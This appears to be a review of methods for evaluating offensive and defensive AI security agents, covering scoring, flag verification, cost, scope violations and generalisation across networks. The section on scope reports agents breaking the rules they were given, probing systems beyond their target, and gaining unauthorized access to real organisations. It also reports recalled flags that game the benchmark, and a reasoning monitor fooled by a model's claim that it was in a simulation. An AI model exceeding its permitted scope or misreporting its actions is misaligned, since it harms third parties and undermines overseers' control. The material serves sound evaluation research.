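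*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the company Writer, proposes a simpler score called the Tool Dexterity Index. An agent gets 1 point for using a tool optimally, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. The index is the total divided by the number of opportunities to use a tool. The paper's results come from 3,000 simulated tasks whose outcomes were drawn from distributions the researchers set, so they illustrate the calculation but aren't evidence that the index predicts how real agents perform.

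Both kinds of score can penalize the flexibility that a tool-removal test should detect. Suppose one agent always finds hosts with the scanner, and another always uses the shell, which is slower but works. If the scorer considers the scanner the better tool, ten such choices give the first agent an index of 1 and the second an index of −0.5. When the tester removes the scanner, the first agent fails and the second continues as before, so the index had ranked them in the wrong order.

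A tester can avoid this by giving credit for any available tool that achieves the purpose, and by reporting slowness under cost. The list of available tools has to match the test condition, so that an agent doesn't lose credit for using the shell when it has no scanner. The definition of Tool Selection allows for this. But Jia and colleagues give their judges one or two worked examples from earlier runs, and a judge whose examples all featured the scanner might still mark an agent down for not using it.

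### Routes the scorer did not foresee

If the agent had reached the file through a server that the designers thought was secure, a check on where the file ended up would count this as a success, but a judge expecting the database route might not. On realistic networks, agents sometimes find real vulnerabilities that the answer key doesn't list. According to Jia and colleagues, earlier work found that fixed rules tend to underestimate success for this reason, while language-model judges often overestimate it.

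The best remedy is to check the final state of the network wherever possible, and to have a person read the runs in which the agent reached the goal but matched little of the expected route. Those runs are easier to review when the judge explains its scores. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and compared each agent's work with reference solutions. For each stage of an attack, the judge marks whether the agent covered the reference solution fully, partly or not at all, and briefly explains the difference. A reviewer can then see whether the agent missed a stage or found a way around it.

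Checkpoints are especially prone to this error because they usually come from one person's solution. An agent that takes a different route may skip several of them and still reach the goal. DeepRed largely avoids the problem because each of its challenges has a single solution path, and the people who labelled the runs saw no others. For a challenge with several paths, Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. The tester can then score a run against the sequence it fits best. In the marked-file task, one sequence might lead through the website and another through the database server. Testers who can't list all the routes can use only checkpoints that every route must pass through, such as gaining access to the file, but the score will be coarser.

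### Lucky success

An agent can also reach the goal without doing what the test should measure. It may guess the flag, the string it has to recover, or find a copy in an unprotected backup. Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 recovered flags back through the records. The agent had obtained 72.9% of them through an attack it carried out and another 10.9% through reasoning that people then verified. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

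Most of these unsupported flags (151) were exposed, while in 17 cases the agent recalled the flag or looked it up. In one recall case, the agent couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, remarked that the challenge was "well-known" and wrote down the flag.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The drop varied more between collections of tasks, from 11.4% on one to 29.8% on another. This variation can badly distort a generalisation gap. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks in a familiar collection and 60% in a new one. If the familiar collection's score drops by 29.8% and the new one's by 11.4%, the scores become 56% and 53%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.

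The most direct remedy is to require evidence in the record that a real attack came before the flag. Milner and colleagues used language models to look for this evidence and had security researchers check a sample of 92 runs. The researchers confirmed 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also uses a language model to distinguish real exploits from gaming the benchmark. It cites an earlier result in which the best model judged safety risks in records of agent interactions with only 74% accuracy. People should therefore check a sample of the verdicts each time.

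The strict rule can also be unfair, since a cryptography puzzle may be meant to test whether an agent can work out the flag by reasoning. Testers should report solutions reached by reasoning separately from unsupported ones.

### Ignored cost

A success rate doesn't show whether a solution cost a few cents or hundreds of dollars. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares agents at fixed spending limits, counting a task as solved only if the agent solved it within the limit. On 39 CTF tasks, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. Raising the limit helped it much less on a defensive test, in which agents answered questions about recorded security incidents. Doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

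If a tester compares toolkits at only one limit, the result may depend on the limit chosen. Testers should therefore report success at several limits, as with the step limits in the Lean study. Dollar costs may also miss some of the work an agent does. Kassianik and colleagues treat the shell and Python as free and charge only for the model and certain outside lookups, yet DeepSeek made about 145 tool calls per CTF attempt and GPT-5.5 made about 21. An agent that replaces a scanner with a long series of shell commands may cost little more but take much longer, so testers should also report steps and time.

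Cost per solved task is a poor substitute for these curves. In the CTF comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved task, $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of the tasks. Its cost was low because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and spent almost nothing on them. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored 0%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone choosing a model to use as it is, but it makes the scores a poor measure of skill. A test of tool dependence should also report refusals separately, because if changing the tools or the prompt leads to more refusals, the score will fall even though the agent may be just as capable as before.

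### Actions outside the permitted scope

The agent in the example tried five times to get into the payroll server, which the instructions had put off limits. Final success, checkpoints and reward don't count this as a violation. If the file had been on that server and the agent had broken in and copied it out, all three scores would have gone up.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break the rules they are given. In its 30 web-security tasks, the agent can obtain the flag only by breaking the rules stated in its instructions, so a correct flag proves a violation. Eight models made 1,440 attempts under these rules, and the submitted flags revealed 227 violations. A language-model judge that read the remaining records reported 331 more. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained the flag but not submitted it. In the other 285, it had broken the rules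 without finding the flag.

The judge reported somewhat too many violations. An expert who reviewed 100 of the judged records without seeing the verdicts found no missed violations but disagreed with 14 of the 50 reported ones. If that rate held for all 331 reported violations, about 240 would be real, so the flag check would still have missed roughly half of all violations. Scope can also be open to interpretation. In an earlier set of 100 records, all five human annotators agreed on only 68.

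More capable models weren't consistently better or worse at keeping to the rules. Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71%. With restrictions, Opus stayed within scope in 70% of its runs and Sonnet in 34%. Caldwell and colleagues regard such violation rates as an upper bound for tasks that can be solved within the rules, because their agents had no permitted way to finish. But removing a tool or blocking a tactic makes the permitted route harder, which may also push an agent to break the rules, so some successes after such a change may come from violations.

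The harm can extend beyond the test network. In DeepRed, one agent kept running after its target machine had shut down and began probing other systems, until the researchers stopped it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three more serious cases, in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations during CTF tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. A score based only on whether the agent reached its goal would record such runs as ordinary successes or failures.

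Testers can reduce this risk by stating the scope clearly, but Caldwell and colleagues found that formal wording was no more effective overall than a casual message. The firmer safeguard is to isolate the test network in a way the agent can't change, and to check the isolation before each run. Testers should also count violations separately, because subtracting points for them would let a skilled agent offset an intrusion by solving more tasks.

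The count should be based on what the agent did and which systems it contacted, because the agent's own account may be unreliable. In July, Anthropic largely accepted its models' stated belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and revised that explanation, judging that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased, in the worst case despite strong evidence that the systems were real. In a trial, Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, missed that case because they relied on the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

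## Moving an attacking agent to a network with new addresses

Renumbering a network changes its addresses but keeps its topology and services, so it is about the smallest change a tester can make. Ondřej and colleagues tested seven designs of attacking agent, plus one that acts at random, on a renumbered network, and the win rates ranged from 0% to 95%. They had expected agents that rely on addresses to fail, and agents that ignore addresses or can learn on the new network to lose less. The win rates seem to support this, but several details of the results don't fit.

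### The game and its rewards

The agents had to get the marked file out of the simulated company network within 100 steps, starting each episode from a random staff machine. For each action, an agent chooses one of the five types, the machine to act from, and the host, network, service or file to act on. Ondřej and colleagues count 1,034 such combinations and assume that between 10 and 100 are valid at a typical step. Most of these details are addresses, so renumbering the network relabels nearly every action.

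The agent gets 100 points for the file and loses 1 point per step. The shortest route takes five steps, so the best possible total is 95. The agent loses another 10 points if an episode ends without the file. The paper describes this as a penalty for failed actions, but according to Stratosphere IPS's *Configuration*, documentation from the research group behind the game, the agent loses the 10 points once, for missing its objective. The results fit the documentation. One agent won 40% of its episodes in an average of 62 steps and ran out of steps in the rest, which gives 0.40 × 38 + 0.60 × (−110) = −50.8, exactly the average in the paper.

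This scheme gives an agent almost no guidance until it wins, so two of the agents trained on modified rewards. One got half the points of a win for any action that changed what it knew or controlled. The other got 1,000 points for a win and lost 100 whenever an action changed nothing.

### What each agent sees

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For each valid action, the DQN receives 12 numbers, none of which is an address. They include how many services the agent has found on the target, whether it already controls the target, and what share of the known hosts it controls. The researchers tested two versions, one of which keeps a separate store of successful moves to learn from.

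DDQN, a refinement of the same method, takes in the whole observation, including the addresses, as text. A pretrained language encoder turns that text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The neural network has one output for each concrete action, such as attacking a certain service at a certain address.

The concept-based agent never sees an address. A wrapper replaces each address with a description of the machine, such as an internal host that the agent controls and that accepts remote logins. The agent learns to choose actions in terms of these descriptions, and the wrapper turns the chosen description back into a real address. If several hosts fit the description, the wrapper typically picks one at random.

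MAML and Reptile receive essentially the same 12 numbers as DQN, but the researchers let them practise on the test network before scoring them.

The prompted language model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It reads the state as text, including the addresses, reasons about what it could do with each object, and then picks an action. In LLM-BERT, the same large model writes the analysis, but much smaller language models choose the type of action and fill in the addresses. Ondřej and colleagues trained the small models on games that the prompted model had played on the five training networks.

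| Agent | Sees addresses | Training in the game | Practice on the sixth network | Win rate there | Steps per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | None | No | 6% | – |
| DQN (two versions) | No | 5,000 episodes | No | 2% and 3% | 10 and 15 |
| DDQN | Yes | Until its learning levelled off | No | 0% | – |
| Reptile | No | 100,000 episodes | Yes | 3% | 58 |
| MAML | No | 100,000 episodes | Yes | 40% | 62 |
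| Concept-based | No | 331,000 episodes | No | 66% | 50 |
| LLM-BERT | Yes | Recorded games | No | 52% | 29 |
| Prompted language model | Yes | None | No | 95% | 28 |

The researchers stress that these are complete systems with very different advantages. The concept-based agent had by far the most training, plus hand-written rules that removed pointless actions. The prompted model had no training in the game, so the sixth network was as unfamiliar to it as the first five. Its 95% therefore shows that a model with general knowledge of networks can do this task from a text description, whatever the addresses, and is not really a measure of transfer.

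The prompted model won 250 of 263 episodes, a win rate of 95% with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The paper reports the rate as 95 ± 22 and cites the wide spread as a sign that the agent is sensitive to chance. However, 22 points is the standard deviation of any single win-or-lose result when the chance of winning is 95%.

### Were the addresses to blame?

The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from DDQN, which won every episode in training but none on the sixth network. To find out why it failed, Ondřej and colleagues took states from one network under four address ranges, computed their embeddings and projected them onto a plane. The states formed four separate clusters, one per range. So the encoder gave the same situation a quite different embedding whenever the addresses changed.

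The clusters show that addresses strongly affect the embedding, but they don't show that this caused the failure. DDQN's outputs are also tied to addresses, because each one stands for a concrete action. Even with a perfect embedding, the agent would have to learn to use a different output to attack the same server. According to *DRL Agent Spaces*, part of the documentation for the attack simulator C-CyberBattleSim, an agent can generalise only if its actions, too, are independent of any particular network. Retraining DDQN with neutral placeholders in the input would isolate the embedding's effect.

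The paper also contains a contradiction. A later analysis of DDQN's behavior reports a win rate of zero on a network it had trained on, which would mean that it had no skill to lose when the addresses changed. DDQN trained on the five networks one after another, so it may have forgotten the early ones while learning the later ones, and the researchers may then have tested it on an early one. This is only a guess, but running the finished agent on all five networks would settle it.

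The explanation fits DQN less well, because DQN still fails even though its inputs contain no addresses. When the researchers trained and tested DQN on the same single network, its two versions won 25% and 35% of their episodes, compared with about 2% on the sixth network. They report an average fall of 28 percentage points and conclude that DQN struggles to generalise even without address information.

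That comparison changes both the test network and the number of training networks. Separating the two effects requires testing an agent that trained on five numberings on one of those five. The paper's analysis of behavior seems to cover this case for one version of DQN. In that analysis, the agent won less often than the random agent on a seen network and about as often as the random agent on the unseen one. If so, the finished agent had no generalisation gap, since it did badly on both seen and unseen networks.

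Yet the same agent had won 37% of its last training episodes. In training, it sometimes acted at random, but in the test it always took the action with the highest estimate. Turning off random actions also lowered the win rate of agents that stayed on a single network, from 48% to 25% for one version and from 52% to 35% for the other. An agent that always takes its top choice gets stuck when that choice achieves nothing, although a filter did stop DQN from repeating some scans. The same agent's few wins on the sixth network took 10 or 15 steps on average, so it seems to have won quickly or not at all.

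*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of trouble. An agent trained under only a few conditions can't determine with certainty which condition it now faces. In effect, this turns even a fully observable task into one with hidden information, and methods that ignore this uncertainty can fail. The theory would apply to DQN with or without addresses in its input.

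DQN's first actions give a simpler reason to doubt that the addresses were responsible. If none of its inputs depends on the numbering, a frozen DQN should receive the same input values on a renumbered network and start with the same type of action. But it began by looking for services and data on the seen network, and by scanning for hosts on the unseen one. Either one of the 12 features does change with the numbering, or the two sets of runs came from differently trained agents. The paper calls the difference curious but doesn't explain it.

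The concept-based agent's results are puzzling in the same way, though less so. Its representation contains no addresses, so renumbering shouldn't affect it. In four of its five training runs, it reached a 95% win rate in periodic tests, and the fifth run stopped after 230,000 episodes without reaching that rate. On the sixth network, its win rate was 66%. Some of the drop may come from the wrapper, which numbers the hosts it describes and picks at random among those that match, so a little arbitrary labelling remains. The unfinished fifth run may also contribute. The results don't include the final policy's win rate on a network it had trained on, so we can't say how much of the drop, if any, is due to the new addresses.

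Even so, 66% is far above what the other trained agents managed without practice on the test network. Removing addresses probably helps, but DQN's result shows that it isn't enough on its own.

### Learning on the test network

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, accepts that a policy may not fit a new network and trains it to be easy to correct. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the two loops of the method. In the inner loop, the agent starts from shared parameters φ, practises on network i, and takes a step in the direction that raises its reward J there:

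φᵢ′ = φ + α∇Jᵢ(φ)

In the outer loop, the method adjusts the starting point itself so that the agent does well after it has practised:

φ ← φ + β∇ Σᵢ Jᵢ(φᵢ′)

Here α and β set the step sizes, and the second gradient is with respect to the original φ. The agent is therefore rewarded for performing well after a little practice, rather than for performing well immediately on every training network. Reptile is an approximation that needs less computation and moves the starting point towards the parameters reached after practice.

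MAML practiced on the sixth network for 150 episodes, in three rounds of 50, with a policy update after each round. Ondřej and colleagues then measured it over 350 more episodes. That is a lot of practice, since at up to 100 steps per episode it could take 15,000 actions on the target network.

Reptile used the same address-free inputs and practised in the same way on the same test network, but it won only 3%, so those factors don't explain MAML's 40%. The remaining explanation is the starting point that MAML's outer loop found. However, the paper doesn't report how MAML does on the sixth network without practice, so we can't tell how much of the 40% it learned there.

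Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested agents without letting them practise on the new targets, but on a different problem. Their agents attacked single machines, each with one of 20 known vulnerabilities. The researchers then changed the machine's ports, services, operating-system version and web pages but kept the vulnerability. An agent trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method compromised 44% of the changed machines, and one trained with an earlier specialised system compromised 14%. Agents trained with MAML on five variants of the original machine, generated by a language model, compromised 92%.

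Those agents had both varied training and meta-learning, and the other two had neither, so variety alone may explain much of the difference. Three variants gave 83% and eight gave 91%, about the same as five. When the new machine had a different vulnerability, the agents needed more training. Beginning from the meta-learned starting point instead of from scratch cut the average training time by about 40%, from 4,045 seconds to 2,429.

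### How the agents got stuck

Twelve of the prompted model's 13 losses ended when it reached the limit on invalid actions. A higher limit would hardly have helped, because every loss lasted until at least step 91, leaving the agent at most nine more steps. It spent much of those games in loops, and it repeated actions more often than in the games it won.

Earlier models had the same problem to a much greater degree. When Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues introduced the game in *Out of the Cage* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo with a simple prompt won none of its 30 episodes on a smaller version of the network, which the researchers attributed to repetition. It won a third when asked to reason before acting. GPT-4 with the same reasoning step won every episode, with new addresses each time. But a random agent that avoided repeating itself also won when given enough steps, so success in this game depends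 a good deal on avoiding repetition.

LLM-BERT won 51.6% of its games on the new network but averaged −6.5 points. A win took 29 steps and earned about 71 points, while a loss subtracted about 89, so it needed to win 56% of its games to break even. On a training network it won 52.2%, and Ondřej and colleagues conclude that its generalisation gap is minimal. That is true of the win rate, but on the training network a win took only 13 steps and the average reward was +12.5. The agent gets the file out about as often on the new network but takes more than twice as long, which would matter a great deal if anyone were monitoring the network.

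The small models inside LLM-BERT learned from recorded games, and this kind of training can make an agent depend on particular names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested this outside security by renaming the actions in 16 environments, such as a simulated household and an online shop, while leaving the actions' descriptions and effects unchanged. In the household tasks, one open model scored 50.5% before any such training, and 49% and 45% under two sets of new names. Training on recorded runs raised its score with the original names to 55% but lowered its scores with the new ones to 44% and 36%. Untrained models mostly held steady under renaming, but GPT-5 mini's score in the online shop fell from 36 to about 1 when meaningless symbols replaced the action names.

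Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Hackphyr* (2024) describes a small language model (seven billion parameters) that researchers fine-tuned on 1,641 questions and answers about NetSecGame and tested with new addresses in every episode. According to Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025), the model won 94% of episodes in the simpler scenarios without a defender. Its training questions were mostly about the rules and which actions were valid, so it may have learned more about the game than about any one set of addresses.

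The average rewards in the paper's final comparison, +62 for the concept-based agent and +64 for the prompted model, are on different scales and can't be compared directly. The +62 is the agent's own modified reward divided by ten. Under the game's scheme, an agent that wins 65.5% of its episodes in 50 steps and runs out of steps in the rest averages about −5, so on this measure the concept-based agent is close to LLM-BERT and far behind the prompted model.

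Ondřej and colleagues also plotted how common each type of action was at each step among the episodes still running. The random agent, a useful baseline, mostly explores at first because nothing else is possible. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame Architecture* explains that an agent can search only machines it controls and copy out only files it has found. The random agent's plots look alike on the seen and unseen networks, so when another agent's plots differ between the two, a difference in the available actions is unlikely to be the reason.

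The prompted model and the concept-based agent go through the same phases on both networks, from exploring to breaking in to copying the file out. On the unseen network, DDQN keeps exploring until near the end of the episode. The researchers distinguish agents that never get past exploration (DQN, DDQN and Reptile) from agents that follow a sensible order but get stuck in loops (the prompted model and, more often, LLM-BERT).

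LLM-BERT's plots show it spending most of its time looking for services on the seen network, and trying to copy data out much more often on the unseen one. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that it gets through the earlier phases more often on the unseen network, but it wins no more often there, and its wins come later. It seems more likely that the plots mostly show failures. On the seen network the wins are over after about 13 steps, and from then on the plot consists mainly of the half of the episodes that fail. Failing episodes seem to get stuck looking for services on the seen network and trying to copy data out on the unseen one.

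### One layout and one new numbering

All the win rates in the study come from a single held-out numbering, and results varied between networks even for the prompted model, which had trained on none of them. In the games recorded for LLM-BERT, the prompted model won 142 times on one training network and 199 times on another. The paper reports substantial variation between the five training networks but doesn't give the number of games played on each. If the numbers were similar, the numbering alone shifted the win rate by much more than the 1.3 points of sampling error. With a different held-out numbering, the win rate might have been 85% or 99%.

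It would be easy to test agents on more sets of addresses. Starting with Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, a later release of the game, a tester can fix the random seed that assigns the addresses, and so run every agent on the same hundred sets.

The study also provides little evidence about agents that train on more than five numberings. Five are few enough to memorize, and DDQN might have learned something more general with new addresses in every episode, much as Janisch and colleagues train their agents. Its 0% result under this training doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

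The agents choose among five abstract actions and never operate a scanner or any other tool, so the results don't show whether agents depend on specific tools. The layout, services and firewall rules also stayed the same throughout.

Finally, the network had no defender. The game has an optional one that looks for repeated actions, and when Rigaki and colleagues switched it on, the GPT-4 agent's win rate on the full-sized network fell from 100% to 50%. Agents that repeat themselves for dozens of steps would probably do worse.

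## Defending networks of a different size or layout

A defending agent has to cope with more than new addresses, because organisations add machines and connect them in new ways, and attackers change their methods. These changes cause different problems, so an agent that handles one may still fail on another.

### A strong competition entry on slightly changed networks

The CAGE Challenges are public competitions to build agents that defend a simulated network. The network in the second challenge had 13 hosts in three subnetworks, including one critical operational server. At each step, the agent could do nothing, look for malicious activity, remove malware, restore a host to a clean state or set up a decoy service. It lost points for the hosts the attacker held and for every restoration, so a perfect score was 0. The two main attackers were BLine, which used prior knowledge of the network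 to go straight to the critical server, and Meander, which had to explore and took over one subnetwork at a time.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered six agents, and the best came second. All six learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. In *Beyond CAGE*, the researchers ran the agents, without retraining, on three altered networks. In the first, four staff machines swapped names and operating systems, which also changed the attacker's route. In the second, two company servers were swapped. The third left the hosts unchanged but gave the attacker extra paths from the staff machines to the servers.

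These are the totals for four of the six agents, over games of 30, 50 and 100 steps against both attackers:

| Agent | Original network | Staff machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 models (second place) | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| One model, trained in stages | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| One model, tuned | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |
| Two-level model | −120 | −177 | −256 | −117 |

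Seventeen of the 18 scores got worse. The exception was the two-level model's score on the network with extra paths, which improved by 2%. The altered networks don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because a simple rule that restores suspicious hosts scored within a few percentage points of its original −824, and so did an agent that does nothing. The trained agents still scored far better than that rule, but the second-place entry, which had learned the original network best, fell behind simpler agents on both swapped networks.

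Wolk and colleagues suspect the decoys caused much of the damage when the servers swapped. Each decoy works only with certain operating systems, and the agents had learned which decoy to put on which host. The researchers consider the extra paths the most realistic of the three changes, since a real defender usually knows what each machine is but not every route between machines.

### Why a standard neural network can't take in new hosts

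The agents in that study received a list in which each position described a particular host. A network of three hosts shows why this is a problem. For each host, the agent receives two numbers, such as whether the host has an alert and how vulnerable it is, and can either check the host or restore it. A standard neural network multiplies each of the six numbers by its own learned weights and produces six scores, one for each action on each host.

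Now two more hosts join. The agent has to take in ten numbers and choose among ten actions, but its neural network has only six inputs and six outputs, so it can't observe the new hosts or act on them.

Developers could reserve ten positions from the start and fill the spare ones with zeros, but the agent would then respond to the new hosts using untrained weights, because training doesn't adjust the weights on an input that is always zero.

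A fixed list also causes trouble when the number of hosts stays the same. If a server and a staff machine swap places in the list, the agent applies what it learned about the server to the staff machine. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) trained standard PPO agents on a new random network of constant size in every episode. These agents struggled to learn a good policy, although the same method worked well when the network stayed the same.

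### One function for every host

A graph-based policy avoids the fixed list by applying the same small function to every host. It treats the network as a graph, in which the hosts are nodes and the connections between them are edges. In a simple version, the policy first averages the features x of host i and its neighbours, and then calculates that host's scores:

hᵢ = σ(W · average of x over host i and its neighbours + b)

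sᵢ = V hᵢ + c

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and sᵢ holds one score for each action on host i. The learned values W, b, V and c are the same for all hosts, so the policy can handle a different number of hosts without retraining. It applies the formula once per host, which gives six scores for three hosts and ten for five. Reordering the hosts in the list reorders their scores in the same way.

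An entity-based policy also applies the same function to every host, but it doesn't need to know how the hosts are connected. It takes a list of any length, with one entry per host. It then uses attention, a method for learning how much each entry should draw on the others.

Neither approach guarantees good decisions on the larger network. In the graph version above, a host's scores depend only on its immediate neighbours, so the policy can't take into account more urgent activity elsewhere. Designers can add a summary of the whole network, but the network's size then affects that summary. If the summary adds up the alerts, the total never exceeds three when training on three hosts, but with five hosts it can reach five, a value that never occurred in training. Averaging keeps the number in the familiar range, but a single alert then raises the average by a fifth instead of a third.

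### New layouts

King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested three of their own graph-based designs on the CAGE network in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. All three use the same type of graph layers and the same training settings. The fixed-order design joins the graph layers' outputs into one list with a position for each host, as a standard neural network does. The local design scores each host from its surroundings, and the global design adds a summary of the whole network. On the original network they scored −57, −62 and −60 respectively, against −55 for the competition winner, so the flexibility of the local and global designs lowered scores by only a few points.

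The researchers then shuffled the position of every host. The fixed-order design's score fell to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random (−1,999), while the scores of the local and global designs changed by less than 2%. Since the designs had so much else in common, the fixed order very likely caused the drop. However, the steady scores are little evidence of skill, because the local and global designs ignore the order of the hosts by construction and nothing else about the network changed.

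A second experiment, in a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan, tested agents on layouts they had not seen in training. Each agent trained on one random network and then defended 50 others with the same number of hosts. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host.

| Agent | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Fixed-order graph design | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
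| Earlier graph design | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Local graph design | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Global graph design | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The last three designs can all take in any network, but that doesn't mean they defend it well. Their scores range from slightly below zero to almost perfect. With ten hosts, the local design did hardly better than the standard neural network and worse than the fixed-order design. The earlier graph design, which King and colleagues adapted from another group's work, had done about as well as theirs in training. They suggest that its learning method explored too little, or that adding up the hosts' features transferred poorly.

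King and colleagues think their designs did best with 40 hosts because a larger training network offers more varied experience. That is plausible, but with a single training network it's hard to rule out chance.

Agents can also succeed on new layouts because the layout hardly matters. The entity-based agents of Symes Thompson and colleagues did very well on 1,000 random networks in Yawning Titan, although they saw only whether each host was compromised and how vulnerable it was, not how the hosts were connected. The attacker they faced picks its targets at random, so an agent can apparently do well by repairing compromised hosts wherever they are. Ignoring the connections would probably hurt performance more against an attacker that follows a route to a valuable server.

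### More hosts, or fewer

Symes Thompson and colleagues also tested their own agents on networks of other sizes. They trained one agent on random networks of each size and then ran it on all three sizes. The score is the average percentage of hosts that remain uncompromised:

| Trained on | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
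| 20 hosts | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 hosts | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

The attacker tries one host per step whatever the network's size, so it holds a smaller share of a larger network and scores rise from left to right. The useful comparison is therefore within each column, between the agent trained on that size and those trained on other networks. Most of the differences are tiny, but on 40-host networks the agent trained on 20 hosts left an average of 4.5% of hosts compromised, compared with 2.4% for the agent trained on 40. There was only one agent per size, so this gap could be a quirk of a single training run.

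The averages also hide a rare but severe failure. On one of the 1,000 ten-host networks, the agent trained on 40 hosts scored 16, while the agent trained on ten hosts never scored below 91.

King and colleagues found that adding or removing one host in the CAGE network usually made little difference to their local and global designs, but the local design did worse after losing a company server. It rarely defended the staff machines, and without a view of the whole network it couldn't tell when to shift its attention. Both designs struggled when the researchers added eight staff machines. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of targets, but didn't train an agent on the larger network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from poor transfer.

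In Yawning Titan, the global design trained on 40 hosts stayed nearly perfect up to about 50. Beyond that, its score fell faster than the local design's, so the summary that helped near the training size seems to have hurt its performance on much larger networks.

#### One agent for several segments

In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) present TERLA, a set of extensions to a standard PPO agent. They used the fourth CAGE Challenge, in which five agents defend separate segments of a network. Four segments have up to 16 hosts each, and the fifth has up to 48.

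TERLA converts the alerts in a segment into a graph and condenses it into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the segment. The agent then always chooses among the same five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised host, and a hand-written rule uses the alerts to decide which host that is. The wrapper in the previous section similarly let an attacking agent choose targets by description. But TERLA's agent can't choose to save a database server before an ordinary staff machine if both show the same alerts.

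| Agents | Average reward | Improvement over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 | – |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard PPO, one agent per segment | −2,825 | 58% |
| TERLA, one agent per segment | −2,773 | 58% |
| TERLA, the same agent in every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

These are the developers' own results, averaged over 100 episodes. TERLA also needed changes to the rewards and the timing of actions, but a standard PPO agent with those changes alone scored only −6,300, so the changes don't explain the improvement.

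The shared agent had trained in all five segments. Its score shows that one policy can handle segments of both 16 and 48 hosts, but not that it can defend a segment it has never seen. It also gathered experience from five segments at once, which may be why it beat the separate agents. A fairer test of transfer would be to train it on four segments and score it on the fifth.

King and colleagues entered their global design in the same challenge, where the number of hosts changes from episode to episode. It came fifth in a ranking that didn't depend on the developers' own evaluation. It learned its policy without hand-written rules, which all four entries ahead of it used.

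#### Retraining at each size

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues at Kitware, an American software company, tested defending agents on larger versions of the CAGE network, with 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026). They trained new PPO agents for each size, so the experiment shows whether a method still works on larger networks, not whether an agent trained on one size can defend another.

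The researchers wanted to change an agent's priorities without retraining it. Its ordinary reward ignores certain critical servers, which handle logins, data and the public website. They combined the trained policy with a second policy that favours actions protecting those servers:

π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_protect

In the adaptive version, α is 1 when the agent observes an attack on one of the critical servers, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents from the start with a bonus for protecting those servers.

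The table gives the results when the goal was to keep all three kinds of critical server available. The first number measures damage to those servers, so lower is better. The number in brackets is the ordinary reward, which covers the rest of the network.

| Hosts | Monitoring only | Ordinary PPO | Trained with a bonus | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 (−3,199) | 0.61 (−588) | 0.01 (−1,146) | 0.08 (−1,842) |
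| 31 | 0.59 (−5,483) | 0.60 (−1,054) | 0.02 (−2,513) | 0.08 (−5,353) |
| 46 | 0.56 (−8,343) | 0.59 (−2,102) | 0.48 (−2,974) | 0.08 (−11,206) |
| 61 | 0.63 (−9,248) | 0.61 (−2,358) | 0.61 (−2,938) | 0.08 (−17,074) |

The rewards in different rows aren't directly comparable, because games on larger networks last longer. Ordinary PPO avoided 82% of the losses that occurred with monitoring alone on the 16-host network, and about 75% on the 61-host network. So a standard neural network can learn to defend a fairly large computer network, as long as it trains on that network.

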